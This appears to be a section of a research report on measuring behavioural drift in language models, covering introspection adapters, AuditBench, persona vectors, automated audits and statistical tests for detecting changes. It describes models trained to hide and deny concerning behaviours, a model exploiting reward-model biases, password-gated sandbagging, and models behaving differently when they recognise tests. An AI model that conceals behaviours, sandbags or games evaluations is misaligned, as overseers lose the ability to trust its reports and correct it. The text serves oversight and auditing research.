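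Plunkett and colleagues' models successfully reported their random preference weights, which seems to count against this explanation, since those weights governed many decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that common sense would not have helped, because untrained models' guesses were essentially unrelated to the weights. But it also points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then be recalling that fact rather than observing how it decides. The distinction matters to a developer because later training could change the decisions without changing the stored fact.

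Blandfort and Pawar did not look inside the models, so their explanation remains untested. They suggest training a probe on an open model's activations to see whether the probe can recover the model's own rates. If it could, the information would be present in the model but missing from its self-description.

### Training moves the target

A developer could measure a model's behaviour and train the model to report the results, but this training can also change the behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a model praises 60 of 100 weak plans, and the developer trains it to report that figure. If the training also raises the rate to 70, the report is out of date as soon as the training ends. The developer could measure again and train the model to report 70, but that might change the rate again. Repeating this works only if the changes in the rate become small enough.

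Blandfort and Pawar observed such shifts in four open models. They measured each model's habit of saying yes as how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirmative answer than when "no" was. They then trained each model on its own measured rates for many kinds of question and tested it on kinds it had not seen. All four models became better at predicting their own habit, but the training also changed the habit, by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 in Gemma-4-31B.

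After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). According to the paper's text, Llama is the model that partly describes its old behaviour, but in the published figures Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). The evidence that training changes behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that models keep describing their old behaviour.

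Training can also make self-reports more accurate without improving self-knowledge. Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41 after training, but the other models' average behaviour also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. Subtracting that change leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The same training made Gemma's self-reports on sycophancy worse, with the correlation falling from −0.11 to −0.34. Gemma tended to predict that it would hold firm in the subjects where it gave way most.

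## Training models to report how they have changed

Training a model to report on its own behaviour can change that behaviour. To avoid this, researchers can train the reporting skill into a separate set of weights, which they attach when they question the model and remove afterwards.

### How an introspection adapter works

In *Introspection Adapters*, Keshav Shenoy and colleagues train an add-on, called an adapter, to make fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. One adapter serves a whole family of models fine-tuned from the same original, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.

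The team first fine-tuned several hundred copies of the original model, each to show a behaviour they had chosen. To make one copy mention tidal pools in any context, they instructed a model to mention them, used another model to discard the replies that didn't, and fine-tuned the copy on the rest. Other copies added mistakes when asked to correct spelling, always chose the cheapest home, or played a safety-minded medical expert.

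They then wrote first-person descriptions of each copy's behaviour and trained a single adapter on all the copies together. At each step, they attached the adapter to a few copies, asked general questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct description more likely. The copies' own weights stayed fixed. In symbols, the training minimises

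L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)], where the model M + Δᵢ + A computes p.

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change in weights that gave copy i its behaviour, A is the adapter, x is the question and y is the correct description. E is the average over copies and questions. If the model gives a word of the correct description a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. The same adapter has to produce a different description in each copy, so it has to draw on Δᵢ, the only thing that differs between the copies when the question is the same.

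A second stage aims to reduce invented reports. The team set aside a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe the copies with those behaviours, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then trained the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The team could then attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model that was not used in its training and ask the same general questions.

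### Results on models trained not to confess

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours and then to deny it. A language model acting as the investigator chats with each one, uses an auditing tool, and submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 per cent of investigations with the introspection adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter by itself described the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Both measures are generous, because a developer who doesn't know the answer would still have to work out which guess or description to believe.

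Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Across 100 questions, it admitted to 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the aim behind all of them. A model that had learned to please its raters might similarly report that it gives a lot of compliments, but not why.

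Larger models gave better reports on new behaviours of the same kinds that the adapter had trained on. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10 per cent at every size. When the team increased the number of kinds in the training data from one to seven, the 14-billion-weight model's rate on such behaviours rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, its rate rose only from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five kinds, and then levelled off.

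Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information that the model already contains. Adding one fixed pattern at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. In a model that attached a safety warning to every sentence, they found words related to this habit inside the model even without the adapter, but the signal faded before the last layers. The fine-tuning may simply make such words more likely, as it may with the word "risky" in a model trained to make risky choices, and the adapter may allow them to appear in the answer. They don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

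### Invented reports

The adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training set. Shenoy and colleagues call the false-positive rate high, but they measured it only for reports of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. They attached an adapter to two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had used to test whether auditors can detect sandbagging. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its answers about those models, and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

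A developer who asked 100 questions would therefore expect about 33 such claims from a sandbagging model and 16 from each of the others. The difference is useful only to someone who knows the second figure, which has to come from models that an outsider has already checked. The details of the claims were also unreliable. The adapter tended to say that the model would fail on some topic unless the user gave a password, because the sandbagging models in its training set had worked that way.

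False reports are most common when the team attaches the adapter to the original model, which has no implanted behaviour. Every copy in the main training set had an implanted behaviour, so "nothing has changed" was never the right answer. The false reports are a serious weakness for detecting drift, because many updates change a model's manner very little.

Adding copies with harmless roles to the adapter's training set lowered its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The team suspects that training on so many harmless copies made the adapter less likely to report harm.

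### Side effects that nobody planned

A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations and later find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters can report unintended changes like this.

They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public library of models. Their makers had started from either Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B and trained them for purposes such as answering medical questions, translating and programming. The team gave each fine-tuned model and its source model 1,523 prompts in 13 categories of harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. Another model scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

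For each category, the shift is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the source model's. A positive shift means the fine-tuned model complies more with harmful requests. A shift smaller than 0.08 in either direction counts as "largely unchanged", one from 0.08 up to 0.60 as "slightly riskier", and one of 0.60 or more as "substantially riskier". Negative shifts of the same sizes count as "slightly safer" and "substantially safer".

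Suppose the source model refuses 16 of the 20 prompts about political persuasion, scoring 1 each time, and scores 3 on the other four. Its average is 28 ÷ 20 = 1.4. After fine-tuning, three of the refusals become replies that score 3. The average is now 34 ÷ 20 = 1.7, so the shift is +0.3 and the correct report is "slightly riskier".

If only one refusal had become a 3, the shift would have been +0.1 and the label would have been the same. The violence category has 327 prompts, so its scores would have to rise by 27 points in total for it to get that label. Labels for small categories are therefore much more sensitive to chance. Three of the four categories that Yoshida and colleagues kept out of training have 35 prompts or fewer, so a single reply can change the label.

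The team also designed a delta-aware adapter. The standard adapter reads the input to each layer it modifies and adds its own output to the layer's result. The delta-aware adapter instead separately reads the output that the source model's weights produce and the output that the fine-tuning adds. This gives it a baseline to compare its current activity with, which an ordinary fine-tuned model lacks. It only works when the fine-tuning exists as a separate set of added weights, as it did for all 213 models.

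The hardest test used new models and new categories together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on direction alone (safer, unchanged or riskier) and on all five labels.

| Method | Qwen, direction | Qwen, five labels | Gemma, direction | Gemma, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Always the commonest training label | 48.4 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
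| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 22.3 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 |
| Probe on the activations | 45.0 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 40.8 |
| Standard adapter | 47.0 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 35.1 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3 | 54.2 | 51.9 | 50.6 |

The delta-aware adapter beat chance and the standard adapter on both models. But for Gemma, always giving the most common label was almost as accurate on direction and slightly more accurate on the five labels. On a stricter measure that gives rare labels equal weight, the delta-aware adapter scored 26.3 for Gemma's direction and the standard adapter scored 36.7, so the delta-aware adapter probably got much of its accuracy by choosing the most common label. The test also covered only 12 Qwen and 9 Gemma models, with four categories each, for a total of 48 and 36 measured shifts. For Qwen, the adapter's advantage over always giving the most common label was about four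 shifts.

Scores without an adapter were low partly because the scoring rules counted an answer as wrong unless it contained exactly one of the five label phrases. Both adapters did better on new models when the categories were familiar. In that case, the delta-aware adapter scored 72.6 per cent on direction for Qwen and 60.6 per cent for Gemma, compared with 64.6 and 53.7 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

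A probe did better on average than either adapter when the models were familiar and the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-report. But an adapter can write a description of what changed, which a probe can't. Another model compared these descriptions with ten reference reports based on both versions' replies, and rated the delta-aware adapter's descriptions above the standard adapter's in every setting.

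A developer could not replace these measurements with a rule of thumb. Fine-tuned models became riskier on average in many categories but safer on copyright, and in many categories the variation between models was larger than the average shift.

### Reports of decision weights

Some training aims at more precise reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preference weights by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary people. Each person made a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each person had weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices per person but were never shown the weights.

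The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting a statistical model to new choices the models made. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with .10 and −.01 for the original models.

The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the imaginary people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The researchers also report that this training improved the models' descriptions of preferences they had before any of the fine-tuning, which suggests the models learned more than how to recall implanted numbers.

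The "correct" weights in this training were the random ones that the researchers had designed. The models' choices followed these weights closely but not perfectly, with correlations of .84 and .87. Plunkett and colleagues used the designed weights deliberately, because otherwise the models might only have learned to report where they departed from the design. But the labels therefore differed slightly from the weights that the models actually used.

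### Reports that keep up with changed behaviour

A model trained on labels that disagree with its behaviour could learn either to repeat the labels or to describe its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that under some conditions the model describes its own behaviour.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether its answer changed. This gave them labels such as "The response would change to B" if the hint were removed. They then trained the model on two goals at once, with a total loss of

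explanation error + λ × behavioural drift.

The explanation error falls as the model learns to give the labelled explanations. The drift term grows as the model's ordinary answers move away from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of this term.

The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some labels went out of date. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behaviour rather than the labels 79 per cent of the time. In similar experiments, the figure was 82 per cent for moral verdicts on Reddit posts and 63 per cent for whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal. Guo and colleagues call this tendency introspective coupling. Without the drift term, behaviour moved further from the original, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

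The model might have drifted towards behaviour that is easier for anyone to explain. To check, the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the new model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent when the new model explained itself. Song and colleagues made a similar comparison between near-twins, but here the model did have an advantage over its twin.

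The coupling also persisted when the labels were poor. When the team replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell to 69 per cent, but its explanations still fitted its own behaviour best. In another experiment, the model learned answers to made-up science questions without seeing any explanations for them. In 90.5 per cent of cases, it then correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to those questions.

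These results are more encouraging than those of Blandfort and Pawar, but Guo and colleagues' models only had to explain single answers, not predict rates over many situations.

The effect may not extend to introspection adapters. When Guo and colleagues trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, coupling appeared only at rank 96 or higher. Rank limits how many independent directions the added weights can use, and Yoshida and colleagues' standard adapter had a rank of 16. Guo and colleagues also can't fully explain when coupling occurs. They expected it to depend on the labels staying close to the model's current behaviour, but faster training made it stronger even though the behaviour drifted further.

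As with Binder and colleagues' models, these explanations describe current behaviour without reporting that anything has changed, which the training never asked for.

### Where the labels come from

All four methods need correct answers to train on, and the researchers supplied these rather than relying on the models to examine themselves. Shenoy and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance, and Plunkett and colleagues designed the decision weights. Yoshida and colleagues ran 1,523 prompts on both versions of each model, and Guo and colleagues compared answers with and without a hint. Training a model to report changes in warmth therefore first requires copies with known differences in warmth, or a way to measure warmth from outside the model.

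Once a developer has an adapter, questioning another fine-tuned model takes little effort. This matters less when an external test already exists, because the developer could run that test on the new model. An adapter would be most valuable for detecting a change that nobody had thought to test for, but its reports are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, so the developer would need an outside measurement to check a surprising report.

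An adapter is also tied to the original model whose copies it was trained on. It could help with a series of fine-tuned updates to that model, but a new generation with new weights would probably need a new set of copies and a new adapter.

The report also comes from a slightly different model from the one people use. Users talk to M + Δ, while the developer questions M + Δ + A, so the deployed chatbot still can't describe the change when a user asks. The difference is greater with the delta-aware adapter, which replaces the fine-tuning's normal contribution at each layer with its own processed version. The model that gives the report therefore doesn't run the fine-tuned behaviour in the usual way.

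A developer could train the deployed model itself to report how it has changed, as Guo and colleagues did, but the training may also affect the model in other ways. Of the two versions they checked, one lost about 5 points on GSM8K math problems and 7 on a truthfulness test, while the other lost at most 2 points on any test.

### Tone and manner

None of these four studies trained a model to report changes in its warmth or tone and then checked the reports against measured changes. The closest case is an AuditBench model that gives Anthropic researchers uniformly positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Shenoy and colleagues tested it along with a model that cheats on programming tests, and neither reported its behaviour without an adapter.

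When the team added the behaviours after training the adapter, the adapter reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of its answers. When the original model already had the behaviours during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. An adapter may therefore be worse at reporting a flattering manner if it was there from the start than if a later update introduced it.

The scoring would also need to be stricter for tone. Under the judge's instructions in the main experiments, "I have issues with response length" counts as a correct report from a model that writes very long answers, even though the report doesn't specify whether they are too long or too short. By that standard, a report of "issues with warmth" could pass whether the model had become warmer or colder.

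One false alarm did concern tone. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests written in code. A summarising model then made five guesses about one of these models, based on the adapter's answers. One guess was that the model had a uniformly negative, critical or discouraging tone. They count this guess as related to the model's willingness to comply, but nothing in the fine-tuning they describe would teach a negative tone.

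The collection that Yoshida and colleagues used includes at least two models that, judging by their names, talk like pirates. The adapters never learned to report this obvious change of manner because the labels cover only harmful compliance. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on warm, empathetic replies, and its explanations still matched its behaviour as that behaviour changed. But the explanations were about how hints affected its answers, and the team didn't ask whether the model had become warmer.

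A direct test would involve training the adapter on copies of the model labeled as slightly warmer, slightly colder or unchanged, then testing it on models whose manner had shifted as a side effect of other training. People or another model could assign these labels by rating the copies' replies for warmth. If the adapter were also meant to report how users receive the change, the labels for that would have to come from users.

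## How changes in presence are measured from outside

Developers and outside researchers monitor behaviour and reception with different instruments, and most of these instruments measure behaviour.

### The same prompts for every version

The simplest tool is a fixed set of prompts. A developer might write 500 requests for feedback on business plans, run them on every new version with the same settings, and have a grader, often another language model with written instructions, score the replies. Warmth is hard to score consistently, so the developer may have the grader check for something more specific, such as whether the reply opens with praise. This gives a rate or an average score for each version.

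*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts for measuring sycophancy. Each prompt is a single message from an invented user. The messages vary in subject, stakes, the kind of pressure they apply (such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority), and how open the user seems to disagreement. The researchers labelled each user's claim in advance, for example as invalid or contested. Without those labels, a grader might count agreement with a correct user as sycophancy.

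Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to test what such a comparison can detect. He wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions and had a model reword each question in six ways. One set tests self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all, so he knew which versions should differ.

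He also asked each of 40 model set-ups every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same set-up, so any difference between them was due to chance. On self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. Without this check, a developer could easily mistake a 3-point difference between two versions for drift.

### How many replies a comparison needs

If the measure is the share of replies that open with praise, a standard formula gives the number of replies needed from each version:

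n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old version's rate and p₂ is the new version's. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance (its statistical power) of detecting a change of the stated size.

For a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 replies per version. For a rise from 10 to 25 per cent, it gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 100. Detecting a small change takes far more replies because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

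| Old rate | New rate | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 25% | about 100 |

A single conversation can't show that the share of replies opening with praise has risen from 10 to 12 per cent. Over 40 replies, the old version of the model would do so 4 times on average and the new one 4.8 times, but chance alone commonly moves the count by about 2 in either direction. The replies also share a user, a topic and the earlier text, so they provide less evidence than 40 replies from separate conversations.

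The formula assumes that the replies are independent. In Kaplan's data, rewordings of the same question produced similar answers, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If praise showed the same threefold increase, about 11,500 replies would be needed instead of 3,800. Adding new questions therefore helps more than repeating old ones. Kaplan counts a well-known eight-question test of emergent misalignment as only eight independent units, however many replies researchers collect.

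Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because some of the variation between questions cancels out. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time. For models with more variable answers, the smallest change he could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points. A report of "no change" is therefore informative only if it states how large a change the test could have missed.

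### Errors in the grader

When Kaplan's grading model scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in his comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions would have helped more than using a better grader.

He also argues that a grader's biases cancel out if it scores both versions the same way. This is true when nothing has changed, but a consistent error can make a real change look smaller. Suppose a grader recognises 80 per cent of replies that open with praise and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the true rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the measured rate rises from 12.5 to 14 per cent. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 8,000 replies per version, compared with about 3,800 if the grader made no errors.

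If the grader changes between two measurements, an unchanged model can appear to have changed. For example, if an update enables the same grader to recognise 90 per cent of praising replies, the model's measured rate rises from 12.5 to 13.5 per cent. The developer can avoid this by storing the old replies and having the current grader score both sets.

Storing the replies doesn't help if the grader shares the model's fault. A grader trained on similar user ratings may treat effusive praise as good manners and score a more flattering version higher. Panickssery and colleagues found that models also tend to favour their own writing when grading.

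Human graders can check an AI grader's results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade conversations with ChatGPT for eight behaviours, including sycophancy and pushing back on the user. GPT-5 was grading a closely related model, but the main results were the same with human grades. The two assistants' turn-by-turn scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. They probably disagreed partly because people differ about where friendliness ends and flattery begins.

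A grader can also follow its rule correctly and still give a misleading result. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports this problem in automated detectors that label how models carry out arithmetic and chemistry tasks. Similarly, a tone grader that counts praise in the first sentence would record an improvement if a new model version moved the praise to the second sentence.

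Some measures need no grading model. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in long coding sessions first with a grading model, and then by checking whether the replies keep to a required format. Six measurable features of the replies also reflected the changes the grader found. Such checks take few resources and are repeatable, but they cover only features that software can count.

### Choosing what to measure

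An overall score can hide a change in one trait. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions together. After entirely harmful fine-tuning, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the margin of error, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Similarly, a single score for presence could stay level while a model became warmer and less candid.

The size of a measured change can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan compared two versions of one of his models, Qwen3.5-9B, one trained on 75 per cent harmful advice and the other on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the version trained on harmful advice scored 30.4 points lower on self-interest. With about 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a long paragraph, it scored only 1.2 points lower. A developer who tests a model only with reasoning on may therefore miss a change that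 appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides changes in warmth in the same way, since Kaplan's main experiments didn't measure tone.

Hardware can affect the scores. The same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so a developer comparing two versions of a model should run both on the same server.

### Comparisons by people

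In a side-by-side comparison, a person reads replies from two versions of a model to the same prompt and chooses one. The developer hides which version wrote each reply and varies the order of the replies. OpenAI used similar judgements to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, hiring 40 contractors to rank replies, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*.

When raters compare replies from two versions of a model, the result is the share of comparisons that each version wins. If raters prefer the new version in 540 of 1,000 independent comparisons, its share is 54 per cent, give or take about 3 points, so the preference is probably real. The share doesn't show why raters preferred that version. To measure warmth, the developer has to ask which reply is warmer, because answers to "Which is better?" also depend on accuracy, length and other qualities.

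Raters also don't have to live with the consequences of the advice, and they usually read a short exchange. A compliment that seems pleasant in one reply may become irritating by the fortieth, but a rater who sees one reply at a time would miss this.

Developers give the new version to expert testers who know its predecessors well and can try whatever they like. These testers can notice a change that nobody has thought to measure, such as a habit of agreeing too quickly. But there are few of them, and they report impressions instead of rates, so managers may find it hard to weigh a tester's feeling that something is off against favourable numbers. OpenAI faced this conflict before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

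A developer can check a tester's impression that a model has changed with a measurement. If the tester suspects that the new version praises bad plans more often than the old one, an engineer can write prompts containing bad plans and run them on both versions. About 100 prompts would be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 25 per cent in the share of bad plans praised, and both versions could answer them in an afternoon.

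### Audits by another model

A fixed prompt usually tests only one reply, but some changes appear only after several turns. In an automated audit, a second model holds a conversation with the model under test. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool described in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditor model plays the user and sets up the situation, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the transcript.

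The input is a short instruction to the auditor. In one example from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the instruction is to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's irrational or destructive plans. The auditor writes its messages in response to what the target says. In the standard version of Petri, it can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

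Anthropic includes automated audits in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The contents of one card show that Anthropic examines character traits as a separate part of its audit, collects reports from pilot users, and monitors internal use. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic describes the model as its most aligned to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores for warmth and character drift, so at least some of these audits measure presence directly.

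Audit results are harder to compare across versions than results from fixed prompts. The auditor responds to the target, so two versions may end up in different conversations. If the auditor can retry until the target fails, the result shows how badly the target can behave but not how often it does so. *Audit tools of the trade* also warns that results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. A developer comparing two versions should therefore keep the auditor model, its instructions and its materials the same.

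### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which is a problem for any test made of artificial conversations. A model that is candid with an auditor but flattering with customers would pass such a test.

Researchers try to make audits harder to recognise. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor continues a real session instead of inventing one. To measure realism, the researchers show a judge an audit transcript beside a real one and record how often the judge mistakes the audit for the real session. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers include real sessions in which a model misbehaved, so the judge can't identify an audit merely because something goes wrong in it. They also scan the transcripts for signs that the model suspects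 a test, but this can find only suspicions that the model puts into words.

A developer with access to a model's activations can also alter them during an audit. Anthropic reports in another system card that it repeated its audits while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test. If the model behaves worse with these representations inhibited, its good behaviour in the ordinary audit may have depended on recognising the test.

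Two grading models gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But the questions that looked most like tests didn't show less drift than the others. Explicit mentions of a test were most common, at 75 per cent, when he put 100 examples of harmful advice in the context, and he found no drift in that condition. He concludes that recognising the test probably didn't affect his results, but that he can't rule it out. He also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

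### Tests on the model a company serves

People outside a company can usually only send prompts and read the replies. They can still test whether the company is serving the model it claims to serve. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from the company's service and from a reference copy of the model. They then calculate how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets. In simplified form, the measure is

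(average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should be about as similar as replies from the same set, so the result should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, a researcher can repeatedly mix the replies, divide them into two random sets and recalculate the measure.

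Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across various alterations, with an average of 10 replies per prompt. It can work with so few replies because it uses many prompts and compares the whole text of each reply, not just one feature such as opening praise. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 served something different from the weights that Meta had released.

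A test that compares whole texts also doesn't identify what has changed. A detected difference could come from a warmer tone, a compressed version of the same weights, or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording). *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares the distributions of chosen text features, which better indicates what kind of change has occurred.

These tests can miss changes too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same kind of test on smaller models with compressed weights. The test never detected the compression more than 20 per cent of the time, and its detection rate was usually close to 5 per cent, the rate of false alarms. Separate copies of the same model could look quite different from each other. A dishonest provider might switch models for only some requests, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts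 that resemble ordinary traffic. For models such as ChatGPT, whose weights are not public, an outsider has no reference copy and would have to save replies before an update.

Outsiders also need to test the product that people use. Developers usually reach a model through a software connection called an API, while most people use a website or an app. Kirgis and colleagues compared the API with the website for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, manic or delusional ideas and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand. Each ChatGPT model had 14 conversations through the API and 14 through the website, for a total of 56.

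Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as it did on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times more often on the website than through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour was smaller and reversed, with more on the website. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5.

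Kirgis and colleagues retested one API model under the same name two months later and found that its behaviour had reversed. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition, but the reversal shows that an outsider can't assume a model is unchanged just because its name is the same.

### Persona vectors

People with access to a model's activations can look for a change inside the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, patterns in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the method. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researchers calculate

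persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

In a toy model with only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for plain ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, 0), so only the first activation would affect the flattery reading. If that activation averaged 1.2 in the old version of the model and 1.8 in the new one, the reading would be higher in the new version. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

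Researchers can take this reading after the model has processed the prompt but before it writes anything, and Lambert reports that it predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. They can also use the reading to screen training data. For example, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training data that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. One set scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, but the paper calls this result hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

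Kaplan compared such internal readings with behaviour. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until harmful advice made up 90 per cent of its training data. Its internal reading for power-seeking rose much sooner, and at 75 per cent harmful advice had already moved 71 per cent of the way to its final level.

But the reading also responded to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice did not make the model's behaviour worse, yet it shifted the reading by about twice the further shift caused by the harmful content. A shift in a "warmth" reading would similarly show that something had changed, but not necessarily warmth. Kaplan's remedy is to compare the new version with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

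*Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers people without access to the activations a partial substitute. It checks each prompt in a session against reference examples that users can write themselves.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Researchers can also use activations to follow a single conversation. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied drift from the assistant character that developers train models to play.

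Researchers computed the Assistant Axis for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each role, along with replies from the model as its normal self. The axis is the model's average activations as its normal self minus its average activations across the roles it fully adopted. A high reading means the model is close to its usual character, and a low one means it has moved towards the other characters.

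The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. In coding and writing conversations, the readings stayed close to the assistant end. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

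The model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, so the word "drift" can mislead by suggesting a gradual slide. The content of the user's message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reading moved from the one before. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the readings high, while emotional disclosures and demands for the model to describe its inner experience lowered them. A developer comparing two versions of a model over long conversations therefore needs to use similar user messages with both.

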